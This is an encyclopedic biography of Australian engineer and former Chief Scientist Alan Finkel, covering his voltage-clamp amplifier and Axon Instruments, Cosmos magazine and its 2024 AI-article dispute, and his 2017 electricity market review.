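# Alan Finkel: neuroscientist, engineer and Australia's Chief Scientist

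## Education, career and honours

Alan Finkel (born 17 January 1953) is an Australian electrical engineer and neuroscientist. From 2016 to 2020 he was Chief Scientist of Australia, the federal government's independent adviser on science, technology and innovation. Before that he built and sold a company that made instruments for studying nerve cells, paid for the launch of a science magazine and chaired the governing council of Monash University in Melbourne. He later advised the government on low-emissions technology and in 2025 co-founded ProudlyHuman, a company that certifies creative works as made by people rather than AI.

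Finkel told engineering graduates in *The Finkel Files* (2017) that there was "no grand strategy" in any of this. Most of the dates below come from the entry *Finkel, Alan Simon* in the Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation.

| Years | Position or event |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Bachelor of Engineering with honours, Monash University |
| 1981 | PhD in electrical engineering, Monash University |
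| 1981–1982 | Research fellow, Australian National University, Canberra |
| 1983–2004 | Founder and chief executive, Axon Instruments, California |
| 2004–2005 | Chief technology officer, Molecular Devices, the buyer of Axon |
| 2004–2018 | Co-founder and financial backer of *Cosmos* magazine |
| 2008–2016 | Chancellor of Monash University |
| 2009–2012 | Chief technology officer, Better Place Australia |
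| 2012–2025 | Co-founder of Stile Education, and its head except while Chief Scientist |
| 2013–2015 | President of ATSE, the national engineering academy |
| 25 January 2016 – 31 December 2020 | Chief Scientist of Australia |
| 2021–2022 | Special Adviser to the government on low-emissions technologies |
| 2025– | Executive chairman, ProudlyHuman |

### An engineering doctorate about snails

As a boy, Finkel expected to become a doctor. He changed his mind while filling in his university application form, because he realised he cared more about how the body works than about making people well. He told this story in a speech to biomedical engineers, reproduced in the Office of the Chief Scientist's *Biomedical honour David Dewhurst Award* (2019). After his first degree he had no job in view, so he stayed at Monash for a PhD.

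The title of Finkel's thesis, *Chloride-selective cholinergic receptor/channels in snail neurones*, looks out of place in a department of electrical engineering. The department's link to neuroscience dates from the early 1960s, when Doug Lampard, its first professor, recruited Steve Redman, a young telephone engineer who agreed to come if he could study neuroscience. In the Australian Academy of Science's *Professor Steve Redman, Neuroscientist* (2025), Redman recalled an earlier visit with Lampard to a Sydney laboratory, where a physiologist was recording from cells at the back of a cat's eye. The cells sent messages to the brain as impulses, which Redman, then working on digital communication, saw as a digital code. He sat in on medical lectures, wrote a doctorate on spinal reflexes, worked in Oxford and returned to Monash to set up a laboratory. Finkel became his last PhD student there.

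The subject also suited an engineer, because it involved measuring very small electric currents, which is a problem in electronics. An ion channel is a protein in a cell's membrane that carries the cell's electrical signals by letting charged atoms through. "Cholinergic" channels respond to acetylcholine, one of the chemicals nerve cells use to signal to each other. Those in the thesis let chloride through, turning the chemical signal into an electric current. Snails are convenient because many of their neurones are large enough to take an electrode easily. Their activity also varies from silence to rhythmic bursts, much as it does among different classes of neurone in a mammal's brain, according to *Snail Brain*, an Emory University laboratory exercise for students.

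Lampard told Finkel that he could have any equipment he wanted as long as he designed and built it himself. By his own account, Finkel modified his apparatus until three in the morning and tried it out the next day. Redman remembered him as less interested in how the nervous system worked than in the equipment for studying it, a description that fits the next twenty years of Finkel's career.

Finkel's thesis is usually dated 1980, while the Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation lists his doctorate under 1981. The dates are compatible, since examiners must read a thesis before the university confers the degree.

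Redman moved to the Australian National University, and Finkel followed him there, spending two years as a research fellow at its John Curtin School of Medical Research. They developed an amplifier that could control a nerve cell's voltage and measure its current through a single electrode. Finkel founded Axon Instruments in 1983 to sell the amplifier. Molecular Devices, an American competitor in laboratory instruments, bought the company in 2004 for US$140 million.

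### *Cosmos*

The sale left Finkel with money and, since he was no longer a chief executive, a little more time. He had been an avid reader of *Newton*, an Australian science magazine that had folded, and knew its former editor, Wilson da Silva. Da Silva and the publisher Kylie Ahern were planning a new magazine, and Finkel became "the substantial investor", as he said in ABC Radio National's *In Conversation With Alan Finkel* (2005). They set up the company in 2004 and launched the first issue on 22 June 2005.

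Finkel wanted *Cosmos* to be a glossy magazine like *Vanity Fair* that people would keep, with stories structured like short fiction that kept the science intact. He told Beran in an interview for *What Alan Finkel did next* (2005) that the real reward would be the first reader to tell him the magazine had made them choose biology or physics. At first he was not involved in running it day to day, because he was still working full time for Molecular Devices and flying from Melbourne to the United States about once a month.

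Da Silva edited *Cosmos* and Ahern ran the company until 2013. Finkel's wife Elizabeth, a co-founder and a biochemist turned science journalist, was then editor in chief until 2018. That year the magazine passed to the Royal Institution of Australia, a science charity. Howland noted in *Spotlight On*, a profile of Finkel, that it was a gift from the couple.

The charity kept *Cosmos* for six years. Early in 2024 money ran short and the magazine lost half its staff. In June CSIRO Publishing, an arm of the national science agency, took it over (Karakulak, *CSIRO acquires Cosmos, RiAus education unit*, 2024). Within two months the new publisher faced a public dispute.

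Over two weeks in July 2024, *Cosmos* had published six explanatory articles online, on subjects from black holes to carbon sinks, each with a notice that the magazine's "custom AI service" had generated it. Da Silva and Ahern both criticised the decision, as did contributors. *Cosmos magazine publishes AI generated articles* (2024), an ABC report reposted by the CSIRO Staff Association, sets out the contributors' complaints. Freelancers, whom nobody had consulted, had written much of the archive that the service drew on, and former editors said that these writers kept their copyright. The two editors in charge of *Cosmos* in late 2023, when the Royal Institution applied for a grant to build the service, said that their employer had not told them about it either. Jackson Ryan, president of the science journalists' association, said that an article on what happens to the body after death got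 scientific processes wrong or vastly simplified them, according to Dawn's *Australian science magazine slammed over AI-generated articles* (2024).

CSIRO Publishing replied that it had not trained any model on the archive. This was true of the project but did not resolve the complaint. According to Cosmos' *AI use in the media*, software searched more than 16,000 old stories for those relevant to a question, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 helped to write a draft, and at least two people reviewed and edited it. The ABC reported instead that GPT-4 wrote first and the archive served as a check. Either way, the freelancers' work supplied the facts. OpenAI had also already trained GPT-4 on a vast collection of web pages that included the magazine's own.

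Accounts of the grant also conflict. Will Berryman, the Royal Institution's executive director, said he had meant the tool to help journalists with research, not to generate articles. The Walkley Foundation, a journalism body that administered the grant with money from Meta, said the application had fully explained the project, which would turn existing stories into text, video and audio explainers. The material *Cosmos* then published is closer to the foundation's description. The magazine conceded that it should have explained the project before testing it in public. *Cosmos*, which the Finkels had given away six years earlier, had paused the work by 12 August, according to CSIRO's *Statement on Cosmos magazine* (2024), and the project was still on hold on 27 August, according to the CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO reveals controversial AI project at Cosmos now on hold* (2024).

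According to Wilson da Silva's *News Scrapbook*, CSIRO Publishing announced the end of the print edition on the magazine's twentieth anniversary. Print readership had fallen by more than 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024, to 110,000, compared with 480,000 for *Australian Geographic*.

### Chancellor of Monash

Finkel became chancellor of Monash University in 2008, the first Monash graduate to hold the post, and served for eight years. Reference works differ on whether his term ended in 2015 or 2016, and eight years from early 2008 would have ended around the turn of 2016. The chancellor of an Australian university presides at ceremonies such as graduations and chairs the governing council, which appoints the vice-chancellor and oversees strategy and finances. The vice-chancellor is the chief executive, who manages the staff and budget and is responsible for teaching and research.

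A council decides as a body, so it is hard to isolate what any one chair achieved. The Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences' *Professor Alan Finkel* credits him in general terms with promoting education and research, including medical research. He also chaired the board of Monash University's National Research Centre for Prevention of Child Abuse for two years. Sources disagree on whether he was the university's seventh or eighth Chancellor. Monash's *Dr Alan Finkel AO* lists him as the eighth, and the university's own count deserves more weight, although the profile doesn't list his predecessors to confirm it.

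While chancellor, Finkel also worked as chief technology officer of Better Place Australia, which set out to build charging networks for electric cars, from 2009 to 2012. In 2012 he co-founded Stile Education, which supplies schools with science curriculum materials. He handed it over when he became Chief Scientist, returned as chair afterwards, and left when the American company Curriculum Associates bought it in 2025. At ATSE, an academy that elects Australia's leading engineers and applied scientists as members, he led the development of STELR, a science programme that nearly 500 schools adopted. He was the academy's president from 2013 to 2015.

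### Chief Scientist

After Monash, Finkel tried to retire. He told Howland it was the first thing he had "failed at miserably". Someone rang to suggest he put his name forward for Chief Scientist, a job he had not sought. The government announced his appointment in October 2015, and the Australian Academy of Science (2015) welcomed it on the 27th.

The federal government appoints the Chief Scientist for a fixed term. Under the contract, as Finkel described it, the holder advises the Prime Minister, the science minister and other ministers, represents Australia at scientific meetings abroad and talks to the public about science. The office has no decision-making power. In the foreword to *Australia’s Chief Scientist* (2020), his office's review of his five years in the role, Finkel wrote that ministers had no obligation to act on his advice but had largely accepted it. He attributed this to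 wide consultation, including with the ministers themselves. His account is plausible, but it is a self-assessment.

The Chief Scientist has modest resources but has access to senior people in government. Finkel had a staff of about a dozen, and government departments set up temporary taskforces for the large reviews. The Chief Scientist is executive officer of the National Science and Technology Council, which the Prime Minister chairs, and leads a twice-yearly forum of chief scientists from the states and territories.

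In 2016 Finkel chaired the expert group that drew up a roadmap of the infrastructure Australian researchers would need over the coming decade. His role was advisory, and the government decided what to fund. In the 2018 Budget it committed A$1.9 billion, bringing the total, with money already announced, to A$2.2 billion over twelve years. It also promised to commission a new roadmap every five years.

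Finkel co-chaired a review of the tax incentive for company research in 2016 and, after the bushfires of 2019–20, chaired the panel that worked with CSIRO on a report about disaster resilience. He also started projects himself, and in the second half of his term he took up the quality of published research. He argued in speeches and in *Nature* that researchers respond to incentives, so research would improve only once grants and promotions depended on its quality. His best-known advice was on electricity, hydrogen and the COVID-19 pandemic.

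The physicist Cathy Foley succeeded Finkel as Chief Scientist at the start of 2021. He spent the next two years as the government's Special Adviser on low-emissions technologies. The Conversation lists him as the current chair of the Australian Research Council's Centre of Excellence for Quantum Biotechnology. In 2025 he chaired the expert advisory group for *Peace of Mind*, the Australian Human Rights Commission's report on neurotechnology (devices that record or alter brain and nerve activity). In 2026 he chaired an expert group on combatting antisemitism for the Group of Eight, an association of research-intensive universities. The expert group delivered its findings in June.

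### Honours

Finkel has received three ranks of the Order of Australia, the country's main civil honour. He became a Member (AM) in January 2006 for service to biomedical science, particularly the design and manufacture of electronic instruments, and for supporting medical research and education. He became an Officer (AO) in June 2014 for service to science and engineering, university administration and philanthropy, and "as an advocate for the protection of children", which presumably refers to the research centre at Monash. In January 2022 he became a Companion (AC), the highest of the three. The Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation's *Dr Alan Simon Finkel AO, Companion of the Order of Australia* lists the reasons as energy innovation, research infrastructure, the responses to climate change and COVID-19, and science and engineering education. He did most of this work as Chief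 Scientist.

Engineering bodies have honoured Finkel mostly for his instruments. He received the 2005 Clunies Ross Award for facilitating international neuroscience research, and told ABC Radio National that it was for the amplifier he had developed in Canberra in the early 1980s. The IEEE, the international professional body for electrical engineers, gave him its Joseph F. Keithley Award for fast and accurate measurement of electrical signals in the brain and other cells. Lists of his honours date this award to either 2018 or 2019, and the correct year is unclear. In 2015 the British-based Institution of Engineering and Technology gave him the Mountbatten Medal, which is awarded more broadly for promoting electronics or information technology and their uses.

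In February 2026 Monash University renamed Building 94 on its Clayton campus, where Finkel had studied, the Alan Finkel Building for Technology and Design. The university's archive photograph *Dr Alan Finkel speaking at the naming of the Alan Finkel Building* (2026) dates the ceremony to 11 February. The university said the name recognised his contributions as a graduate and former Chancellor. Its announcement also acknowledged two decades of donations from the Alan and Elizabeth Finkel Foundation, which funded, among other things, a project to preserve endangered Indigenous languages and stories in 3D animation.

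## The single-electrode voltage clamp and Axon Instruments

In Canberra, Steve Redman wanted to study the motor neurones of the spinal cord, the cells that make muscles contract in a reflex. His planned experiment needed a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage across a cell's membrane at a chosen value and measures the current needed to keep it there. Researchers normally put two electrodes into one cell, one to measure voltage and one to pass current. Each electrode was a glass tube drawn to a tip of a micron or less, which they steered under a microscope into a cell that might be only ten microns across.

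The motor neurones Redman studied lay about a millimetre inside the spinal cord, out of sight. A researcher could push one electrode in blind and recognise a motor neurone by its electrical activity. Finkel told ABC Radio National that the chances of getting a second electrode into the same cell were "effectively zero". His job was to make a single electrode perform the functions of both.

### What a voltage clamp measures

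A cell's membrane conducts better when more of its ion channels are open. Most experimenters want to know this conductance, but they cannot measure it directly, so they measure current and calculate the conductance from it.

Two things complicate this. The membrane stores charge, like a capacitor, so some of the current goes into charging it and never passes through a channel. The total current is

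Im = Ii + C·dV/dt

where Ii is the current through the channels, C the membrane's capacitance and dV/dt the rate at which the voltage changes. Most channels also open and close in response to voltage, so a voltage that drifts during the experiment alters the very thing under study. Holding the voltage still solves both problems. The second term drops to zero, and the current that remains is proportional to the conductance.

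Kenneth Cole and George Marmont developed the first voltage clamps in 1949, according to Molecular Devices' *A Brief History of Patch-Clamping*. They worked on the squid's giant nerve fibre, which is wide enough to take a wire. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the method to work out how sodium and potassium channels produce a nerve impulse. They published their model in 1952 and shared a Nobel Prize in 1963.

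An ideal clamp would be a battery, a switch and a wire with no resistance. In a real one, an amplifier compares the membrane's voltage with the commanded voltage and drives current into the cell until the two nearly match. Halliwell, Plant and colleagues, in *Voltage clamp techniques*, derive how close it gets:

Vm = (A·E − Ra·I) / (1 + A)

Here Vm is the membrane voltage, E the command voltage, A the amplifier's gain, I the current and Ra the resistance it meets on its way into the cell. If the command is 50 millivolts (mV) and the clamp must pass 1 nanoampere (nA) through 50 megohms (MΩ), the membrane reaches only 40.9 mV with a gain of 10, but 49.9 mV with a gain of 1,000.

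### Making one electrode do two jobs

The formula requires an accurate reading of the membrane's voltage, which a single electrode cannot give while it passes current. By Ohm's law, 1 nA through a 50 MΩ electrode produces 50 mV across the electrode. An amplifier connected to the other end would read the membrane's voltage plus 50 mV and clamp the sum. Subtracting the extra voltage would work if the electrode's resistance were known and constant, but it tends to drift during an experiment.

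The way out is to alternate. In a discontinuous single-electrode voltage clamp, one electrode switches thousands of times a second between passing current and measuring voltage. Molecular Devices' *What is discontinuous single electrode voltage-clamp (dSEVC)?* describes a cycle that runs as follows:

1. The amplifier injects a square pulse of current. The voltage at the electrode shoots up, almost entirely because of the electrode's own resistance.
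2. An electronic switch cuts the current to zero.
3. The voltage across the electrode dies away, and the reading falls towards the membrane's true voltage. This can take up to nine electrode time constants (a time constant is the time in which the unwanted voltage falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value).
4. A sampling circuit takes a reading and holds it for the rest of the cycle.
5. The amplifier compares the held value with the commanded voltage, and the difference sets the size of the next pulse.

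This works because the membrane loses its charge much more slowly than the electrode does, so its voltage has barely changed when the reading is taken. Molecular Devices' *The Axon CNS Guide* (2006), a laboratory handbook that Finkel contributed to and whose editorial committee he sat on, sets the minimum membrane time constant at ten times the electrode's. Halliwell and colleagues call for a factor of more than a hundred.

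Nine time constants are justified because the current flows for only part of each cycle, so the pulses have to be larger than the average current they deliver. If the electrode injects current for 30 per cent of the time, an average of 1 nA requires pulses of 3.3 nA, which produce 167 mV across a 50 MΩ electrode. About 1.1 mV of that remains after five time constants, and only 0.02 mV after nine.

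### What limits the speed

The electrode's time constant is its resistance multiplied by its stray capacitance, which is the ability of the glass wall and the amplifier's input to store charge. An electrode of 50 MΩ with 2 picofarads (pF) of stray capacitance has a time constant of 100 microseconds, so a wait of nine time constants lasts 900 microseconds. Reducing the capacitance to 0.2 pF cuts the wait to 90 microseconds. Experimenters can coat the glass with silicone, and the amplifier has a neutralisation circuit that supplies most of the stray charge but adds noise.

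The duty cycle is the fraction of each cycle spent injecting current. It must be low enough to give the electrode time to settle, but a very low duty cycle requires very large pulses. At 10 per cent, an average current of 1 nA would need pulses of 10 nA, which would put half a volt across the same electrode. Molecular Devices gives 30 per cent as the best compromise and built it into the Axoclamp, Axon's switching amplifier. Other designs inject current for 25 to 50 per cent of the cycle.

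Switching speed also limits how hard the clamp can correct an error. Let G be the gain, meaning the current the amplifier injects for each millivolt of difference between the sampled and commanded voltages. Let Ti be the length of the pulse and Cm the capacitance of the cell. One pulse then moves the membrane by G·Ti/Cm times the error, and the clamp is stable only if

0 < G·Ti/Cm < 2

At a value of 1, a single pulse removes the whole error. Between 1 and 2, the membrane overshoots by less each time and settles. At 2, it swings back and forth without settling, because each pulse replaces the error with an equal and opposite one. In the handbook's example, a gain of 1 nA per millivolt and a 100 pF cell require 100-microsecond pulses, which at a 30 per cent duty cycle means switching 3,000 times a second. Pulses twice as long would make the clamp oscillate.

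A slow electrode therefore reduces accuracy as well as speed. It requires long cycles with long pulses, which require a low gain, and a low gain leaves the membrane further from its commanded voltage. The table shows these effects for the 50 MΩ electrode, with a 100 pF cell at the best stable gain.

| | 2 pF stray capacitance | 0.2 pF stray capacitance |
|---|---|---|
| Electrode time constant | 100 µs | 10 µs |
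| Wait of nine time constants | 900 µs | 90 µs |
| Full cycle at a 30 per cent duty cycle | 1,286 µs | 129 µs |
| Switching rate | about 780 per second | about 7,800 per second |
| Best gain | 0.26 nA/mV | 2.6 nA/mV |
| Shortfall in sampled voltage while supplying a steady 1 nA | 13 mV | 1.3 mV |

The last row makes the problem look slightly worse than it is. The clamp samples the voltage at the end of each cycle, when the membrane has drifted furthest from the command, so the average voltage is closer to the command than the sampled voltage is.

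Finkel said that the Canberra amplifier typically switched 10,000 to 15,000 times a second. With a 50 MΩ electrode and a wait of the full nine time constants, those rates would require a stray capacitance of only 0.10 to 0.16 pF. Electrodes of lower resistance, or a somewhat shorter wait, would allow more capacitance. As a rule of thumb, the clamp can follow signals up to about a tenth of its switching rate, so Finkel's figures imply a limit of 1,000 to 1,500 cycles per second, consistent with the "millisecond resolution" he described on the radio.

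### How it goes wrong

A user can set the switching rate too high without noticing. Halliwell and colleagues demonstrated this with an Axoclamp 2A on a cultured cell, a hybrid of two tumour lines, whose voltage they stepped from −60 to +40 mV. Switching 8,000 times a second with a gain of 7 nA per millivolt, the clamp brought the cell to the commanded voltage within 10 milliseconds and recorded a smooth, declining current. When they cut the gain to 0.3, the voltage visibly fell short, and when they raised it to 20, the voltage and current traces both oscillated. When they returned the gain to 7 and raised the switching rate to 21,000 a second, the voltage trace still looked convincing, but the cell never reached +40 mV. The electrode no longer had time to settle, so the amplifier included leftover electrode voltage in its reading.

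This fault shows only in the raw signal from the electrode, before the sampling circuit. Setting up the clamp properly therefore takes two oscilloscopes, one to show the results and the other to check that the electrode's voltage dies away in every cycle. Without that check, a cell whose channels pass current far more easily in one direction can look almost like a plain resistor.

Even a well-adjusted switching clamp performs worse than a two-electrode clamp. At similar accuracy, the two-electrode clamp has about a third of the noise. If the experimenter raises its gain until the noise matches, it settles about three times faster. Part of the switching clamp's extra noise comes from the neutralisation circuit and part from sampling. An electrode that passes signals up to 20,000 cycles per second would need at least 40,000 samples a second to avoid folding high-frequency noise into the recording,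 but its settling time limits sampling to about 12,500. Molecular Devices, which sold the instrument, told customers not to use it where two electrodes would work. It suited cells that were too small for two electrodes or, like Redman's, hidden from view.

### Who had done it before

Finkel did not invent the switching clamp. R. Brennecke and B. Lindemann published the theory and a circuit design in 1974. W. A. Wilson and M. M. Goldner independently built one and described it in 1975, and according to Halliwell and colleagues, the commercial amplifiers elaborate Wilson and Goldner's scheme. Other laboratories were using the technique before Axon existed. Johnston, Hablitz and Wilson used it to record a slow current in cells of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, which they reported in 1980. Halliwell and a colleague published their own work with it on hippocampal cells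 in 1982.

In *Up to his own devices*, an interview with Finkel, Trudinger (2004) calls voltage clamping of neurones in the intact spinal cord "hitherto impossible" and the single electrode Finkel's breakthrough. The first claim may be fair for those cells, but credit for the single electrode belongs to Brennecke, Lindemann, Wilson and Goldner. On the radio Finkel said that the voltage clamp pre-dated him "by a long shot", but he did not mention the earlier single-electrode clamps.

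Finkel and Redman added speed and a proper theory. Much of the earlier work had dealt with slow currents, but the currents at a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another, are much briefer. In 1983 Finkel and Redman published measurements of synaptic currents in cat motor neurones in the *Journal of Physiology*. Brown and Johnston also published a voltage-clamp study of synapses in the hippocampus that year. Finkel and Redman's 27-page paper *Theory and operation of a single microelectrode voltage clamp* appeared in the *Journal of Neuroscience Methods* in 1984. Halliwell and colleagues, one of whom had used the method before Finkel and Redman published on it, refer readers to this paper for a fuller account of how to optimise the clamp and a "more rigorous treatment" of the duty cycle.

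### From one amplifier to a company

Finkel set up Axon Instruments in the San Francisco Bay Area because his wife had a research post there. He started alone, with borrowed money. Trudinger reported that he knew exactly what he wanted to sell and had it on the market in about eight months. Neuroscience was a small enough field that the company could rely on word of mouth for marketing. It made a profit in its first year, which let him repay the loan.

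Deciding what to sell next was harder, because a rival technique was already spreading. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann had recorded the current through a single ion channel by pressing a blunt glass pipette against a patch of membrane. By 1981 they and their colleagues had refined this technique, the patch clamp, into a standard method. If the experimenter ruptures the patch, the pipette opens into the cell and can clamp the whole cell without switching. This is possible because a blunt pipette's resistance is perhaps 1 to 10 MΩ, far below that of a sharp electrode.

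A current of 10 nA through 5 MΩ still produces an error of 50 mV, and a circuit that compensates for 80 per cent of it leaves 10 mV. The switching clamp could therefore still be better for large currents, and some laboratories used it with a patch pipette. But the whole-cell patch clamp became the most widely used way to record from entire cells. Axon also sold patch-clamp amplifiers, along with hardware and software to capture and analyse the data, and released improved models every couple of years.

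Axon had more trouble expanding beyond neuroscience. Its move into instruments for analytical electrochemistry failed, and there was no real market for its early attempts at imaging cells. Finkel was still convinced that imaging could make money, and in 1998 he set up a taskforce to find opportunities. Someone suggested microarrays, glass slides with thousands of spots of DNA that glow to show which genes are active in a sample. Within a week microarrays were the company's first priority, and eighteen months later it shipped the GenePix, a scanner to read them. By 2004, Finkel said, laboratories had installed more GenePix scanners than any other kind of microarray scanner.

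Meanwhile, drug companies had become interested in ion channels. Finkel said the channels play a part in conditions including insomnia, pain, anxiety, diabetes and some cancers, which makes them targets for medicines. Drugs that disrupt channels in the heart can also cause serious side effects. According to Trudinger, the US Food and Drug Administration by then required companies to test all drugs for effects on ion channels.

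A skilled person patching one cell at a time could not keep up with that. Axon responded with the PatchXpress 7000A, which Molecular Devices describes as the first automated patch clamp to record from several cells at once and dates to 2002. Trudinger, writing in July 2004, put the launch in late 2003. That interview was given within months of the launch, so it is probably the better guide to when customers could buy the machine. Axon had designed it for discovering drugs that act on ion channels, and was surprised to find a significant market in later-stage work, including toxicology. Finkel later cited Axon's quality-control practice as a model for certifying AI.

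Axon and Molecular Devices first met on 9 March 2004 and signed an agreement for Axon's sale to Molecular Devices on 20 March. Axon had about 125 employees, and more than 90 per cent of them stayed. Finkel thought the company had grown as far as its management structure allowed, and partly blamed his own habit of staying hands-on with the engineering. Asked what he would do differently, he said he would not start another company overseas. He had moved back to Australia while still running Axon, and found that meetings across the Pacific were no substitute for an office next door.

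Finkel kept working on automated recording after the sale. In 2006 he and colleagues described the population patch clamp, which measures the combined current of many cells in each well of a test plate. With one cell per well, a well can fail to give a usable result if its cell seals badly or has few of the channels being tested. Pooling many cells averages out these differences, so more wells give usable data and results vary less between wells. The method can't show how individual cells differ, but this matters less to a company screening compounds than it would have to Redman.

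The original instrument is still in use. For *Chronic Diazepam Reveals Excessive Homeostatic Gain in SOD1G93A Mouse Spinal Motoneurons* (2026), Reedich, Chen and colleagues used an Axoclamp 2B to record from 372 spinal motor neurones in 78 anaesthetised mice. About half the mice carried a mutation that causes a form of motor neurone disease. The researchers gave some of each group the sedative diazepam for ten days to see whether diseased cells overreact to prolonged inhibition. The drug raised the cells' peak electrical resistance and lowered the current needed to make them fire in the mice with the mutation, but changed little in healthy mice.

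They ran the amplifier as a discontinuous current clamp, in which the electrode still alternates but the experimenter, rather than the feedback circuit, sets the current. A cell's resistance is the change in its voltage divided by that current, so any voltage left on the electrode would be mistaken for a property of the cell. Their electrodes had resistances of 20 to 35 MΩ, and the amplifier switched 8,000 times a second. At the Axoclamp's 30 per cent duty cycle, a 35 MΩ electrode would have nine time constants to settle only if its stray capacitance stayed below about 0.28 pF.

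## Advice on electricity, hydrogen and the pandemic

On 28 September 2016 the whole of South Australia lost power. A storm had damaged parts of the transmission network, according to World Nuclear News' *New blueprint for Australian electricity*. It was the first statewide blackout since the National Electricity Market, the connected wholesale power market and grid of eastern and southern Australia, formed in 1998. Nine days after the blackout, the federal, state and territory energy ministers agreed to a review of the market, led by Finkel.

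In his speech *National Electricity Market reform* (2017), Finkel explained that the ministers wanted a national plan for keeping the electricity system secure and reliable, and had not asked him to analyse the blackout itself. His panel of five received more than 390 submissions and released its report on 9 June 2017.

### The electricity review

Finkel, Moses and colleagues made 50 recommendations in *Independent Review into the Future Security of the National Electricity Market* (2017). Many addressed whether the grid can survive a sudden fault, which engineers call security, and whether there is enough generation to meet demand, which they call reliability.

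The grid's security depends partly on inertia. Coal, gas and hydro stations have heavy rotors that spin in step with the grid's frequency. If a large generator or power line fails, the rotors' momentum slows the change in frequency and gives other equipment time to respond. Wind and solar farms connect through electronics and typically provide much less inertia. The panel wanted transmission companies to maintain a minimum level of inertia in each region, and all new generators to be able to respond quickly to changes in frequency.

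The threat to reliability came from ageing coal stations. Coal supplied 76 per cent of the market's electricity in 2015–16, and about two-thirds of the coal plants would be at least 50 years old by 2035. Their owners could close them faster than anyone could build replacements. The owners of Hazelwood, a large station in Victoria, had given five months' notice of its closure. The panel proposed requiring at least three years' notice.

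It also proposed that new wind and solar projects provide some dispatchable power (power the operator can call on when needed) in regions that were short of it. Several projects could share one battery or gas plant. The law firm Corrs thought this raised a fairness problem because new projects would arguably be paying for backup that existing wind and solar farms also needed. Corrs' *Securing our energy future* also questioned whether building a gas plant only for backup made financial sense.

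A decade of unsettled climate policy lay behind both problems. Parliament had repealed the carbon price in 2014 and cut the large-scale Renewable Energy Target from 41,000 to 33,000 gigawatt-hours in 2015, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chronology*. Existing policies would reduce the electricity sector's emissions by only about 5 per cent between 2005 and 2030, while Australia had promised a national cut of 26 to 28 per cent. Investors expected new rules but could not tell what they would be. The panel recommended an agreed path for emissions and a Clean Energy Target to keep the sector on it.

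### How the Clean Energy Target would have worked

The existing Renewable Energy Target awarded one certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) of renewable electricity. The Clean Energy Target would have admitted any technology with emissions below a threshold and awarded more certificates to cleaner plants. With one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide below the threshold, the rule is

certificates per MWh = threshold − emissions per MWh

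with no certificates for a plant above the threshold. Electricity retailers would have to buy a set number of certificates each year, which would give them a price and the generators extra income.

The panel left the threshold to governments, but according to Corrs its modelling used 0.6 tonnes per MWh. The report lists emissions of 0.37 tonnes per MWh for a new combined-cycle gas plant, which uses its own waste heat to generate more power. That plant would earn 0.6 − 0.37 = 0.23 certificates per MWh. A wind farm, with no operating emissions, would earn 0.6. At a hypothetical price of A$30 per certificate, the gas plant would earn an extra A$6.90 per MWh and the wind farm an extra A$18.

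Jotzo (2017), in *What is a 'low emissions target' and how would it work?*, did the same calculation the day before the report came out. With a threshold of 0.7 tonnes, a gas plant that emitted 0.5 earned 0.2 certificates and the wind farm earned 0.7. Jotzo, an economist, also considered a threshold of 1.4 tonnes, high enough to include coal. The table applies that threshold to the report's emissions figures. The last column shows the main alternative, an emissions intensity scheme, in which plants above a baseline must buy credits from those below it.

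| New generator | Tonnes per MWh | Certificates, threshold 0.6 | Certificates, threshold 1.4 | Credits under an intensity scheme, baseline 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0 | 0.60 | 1.40 | earns 0.60 |
| Combined-cycle gas | 0.37 | 0.23 | 1.03 | earns 0.23 |
| Open-cycle gas | 0.62 | 0 | 0.78 | buys 0.02 |
| Most efficient black coal | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | buys 0.10 |
| Conventional brown coal | 1.14 | 0 | 0.26 | buys 0.54 |

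Wind earns 0.37 more certificates than combined-cycle gas at either threshold. The scheme therefore works like a price on the difference in emissions between two eligible plants. That incentive disappears above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 tonnes, brown coal and the best black coal are treated alike, although brown coal emits over 60 per cent more. A threshold of 1.4 tonnes would fix this, but only by giving certificates to coal, which Jotzo thought would look bad. CEDA's *Reviewing the Finkel Review* pointed out that the higher threshold need not weaken the scheme, because governments would separately decide how many certificates retailers had to buy.

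An emissions intensity scheme covers every plant automatically, and much of industry preferred it. The government had already ruled it out after opposition from its own backbenchers. The panel called both this scheme and the Clean Energy Target credible and was reluctant to say that either was better in principle. It chose the Clean Energy Target because the industry already knew how to trade certificates and because the modelling showed slightly lower prices under that scheme.

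That modelling also showed lower prices under either scheme than under unchanged policy, but this result depended heavily on its assumptions. The modellers added an uncertainty premium to the cost of capital only in the unchanged-policy case, of five percentage points for coal, two for gas and one for renewables. They also assumed that owners of coal stations would put off major refurbishment. The total cost of building and running the system was similar in all three cases. The lower prices therefore came largely from having a settled policy, and would materialise only if investors believed the policy would last.

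### Why the government dropped it

On 14 July 2017, the energy ministers agreed to proceed with 49 of the 50 recommendations. The federal government would not discuss the Clean Energy Target. Mondaq's *Some progress on implementing Finkel Blueprint but gas supply roadblocks remain* (2017) reported that the Labor governments of Victoria, Queensland, South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory said they would commission design work on the target themselves. The article described the future of coal under the target as a battleground within the governing Coalition as well as between the Coalition and Labor.

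In October the energy minister, Josh Frydenberg, cited the falling cost of renewables and storage as part of the background to the decision. At the same conference, Finkel answered that the target "remains a useful tool" however fast costs fell, The Conversation (2017) reported. He had a point, because scarcity sets the price of certificates. If wind and solar farms could make a profit without them, certificates would become cheap and the scheme would cost consumers little.

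On 17 October the government announced a National Energy Guarantee instead. Retailers would have to contract for enough dispatchable power and meet an emissions requirement for the electricity they bought. In Turnbull (2017), *Press Conference with the Minister for the Environment and Energy*, Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull said that wind and solar could now compete without a subsidy. John Pierce, who chaired the body that makes the market's rules, was asked why the guarantee was better than a Clean Energy Target. He said that certificates can finance a power station without regard to what the grid physically needs, and Turnbull adopted that answer.

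Pierce's objection applies to a certificate scheme on its own, but the panel had paired its target with an obligation on new wind and solar projects to supply dispatchable power. Frydenberg replied that this obligation covered only new projects, while the guarantee covered a retailer's whole portfolio. That is a real difference, but it doesn't explain the government's refusal even to discuss the target three months earlier, which was probably due to opposition within the Coalition.

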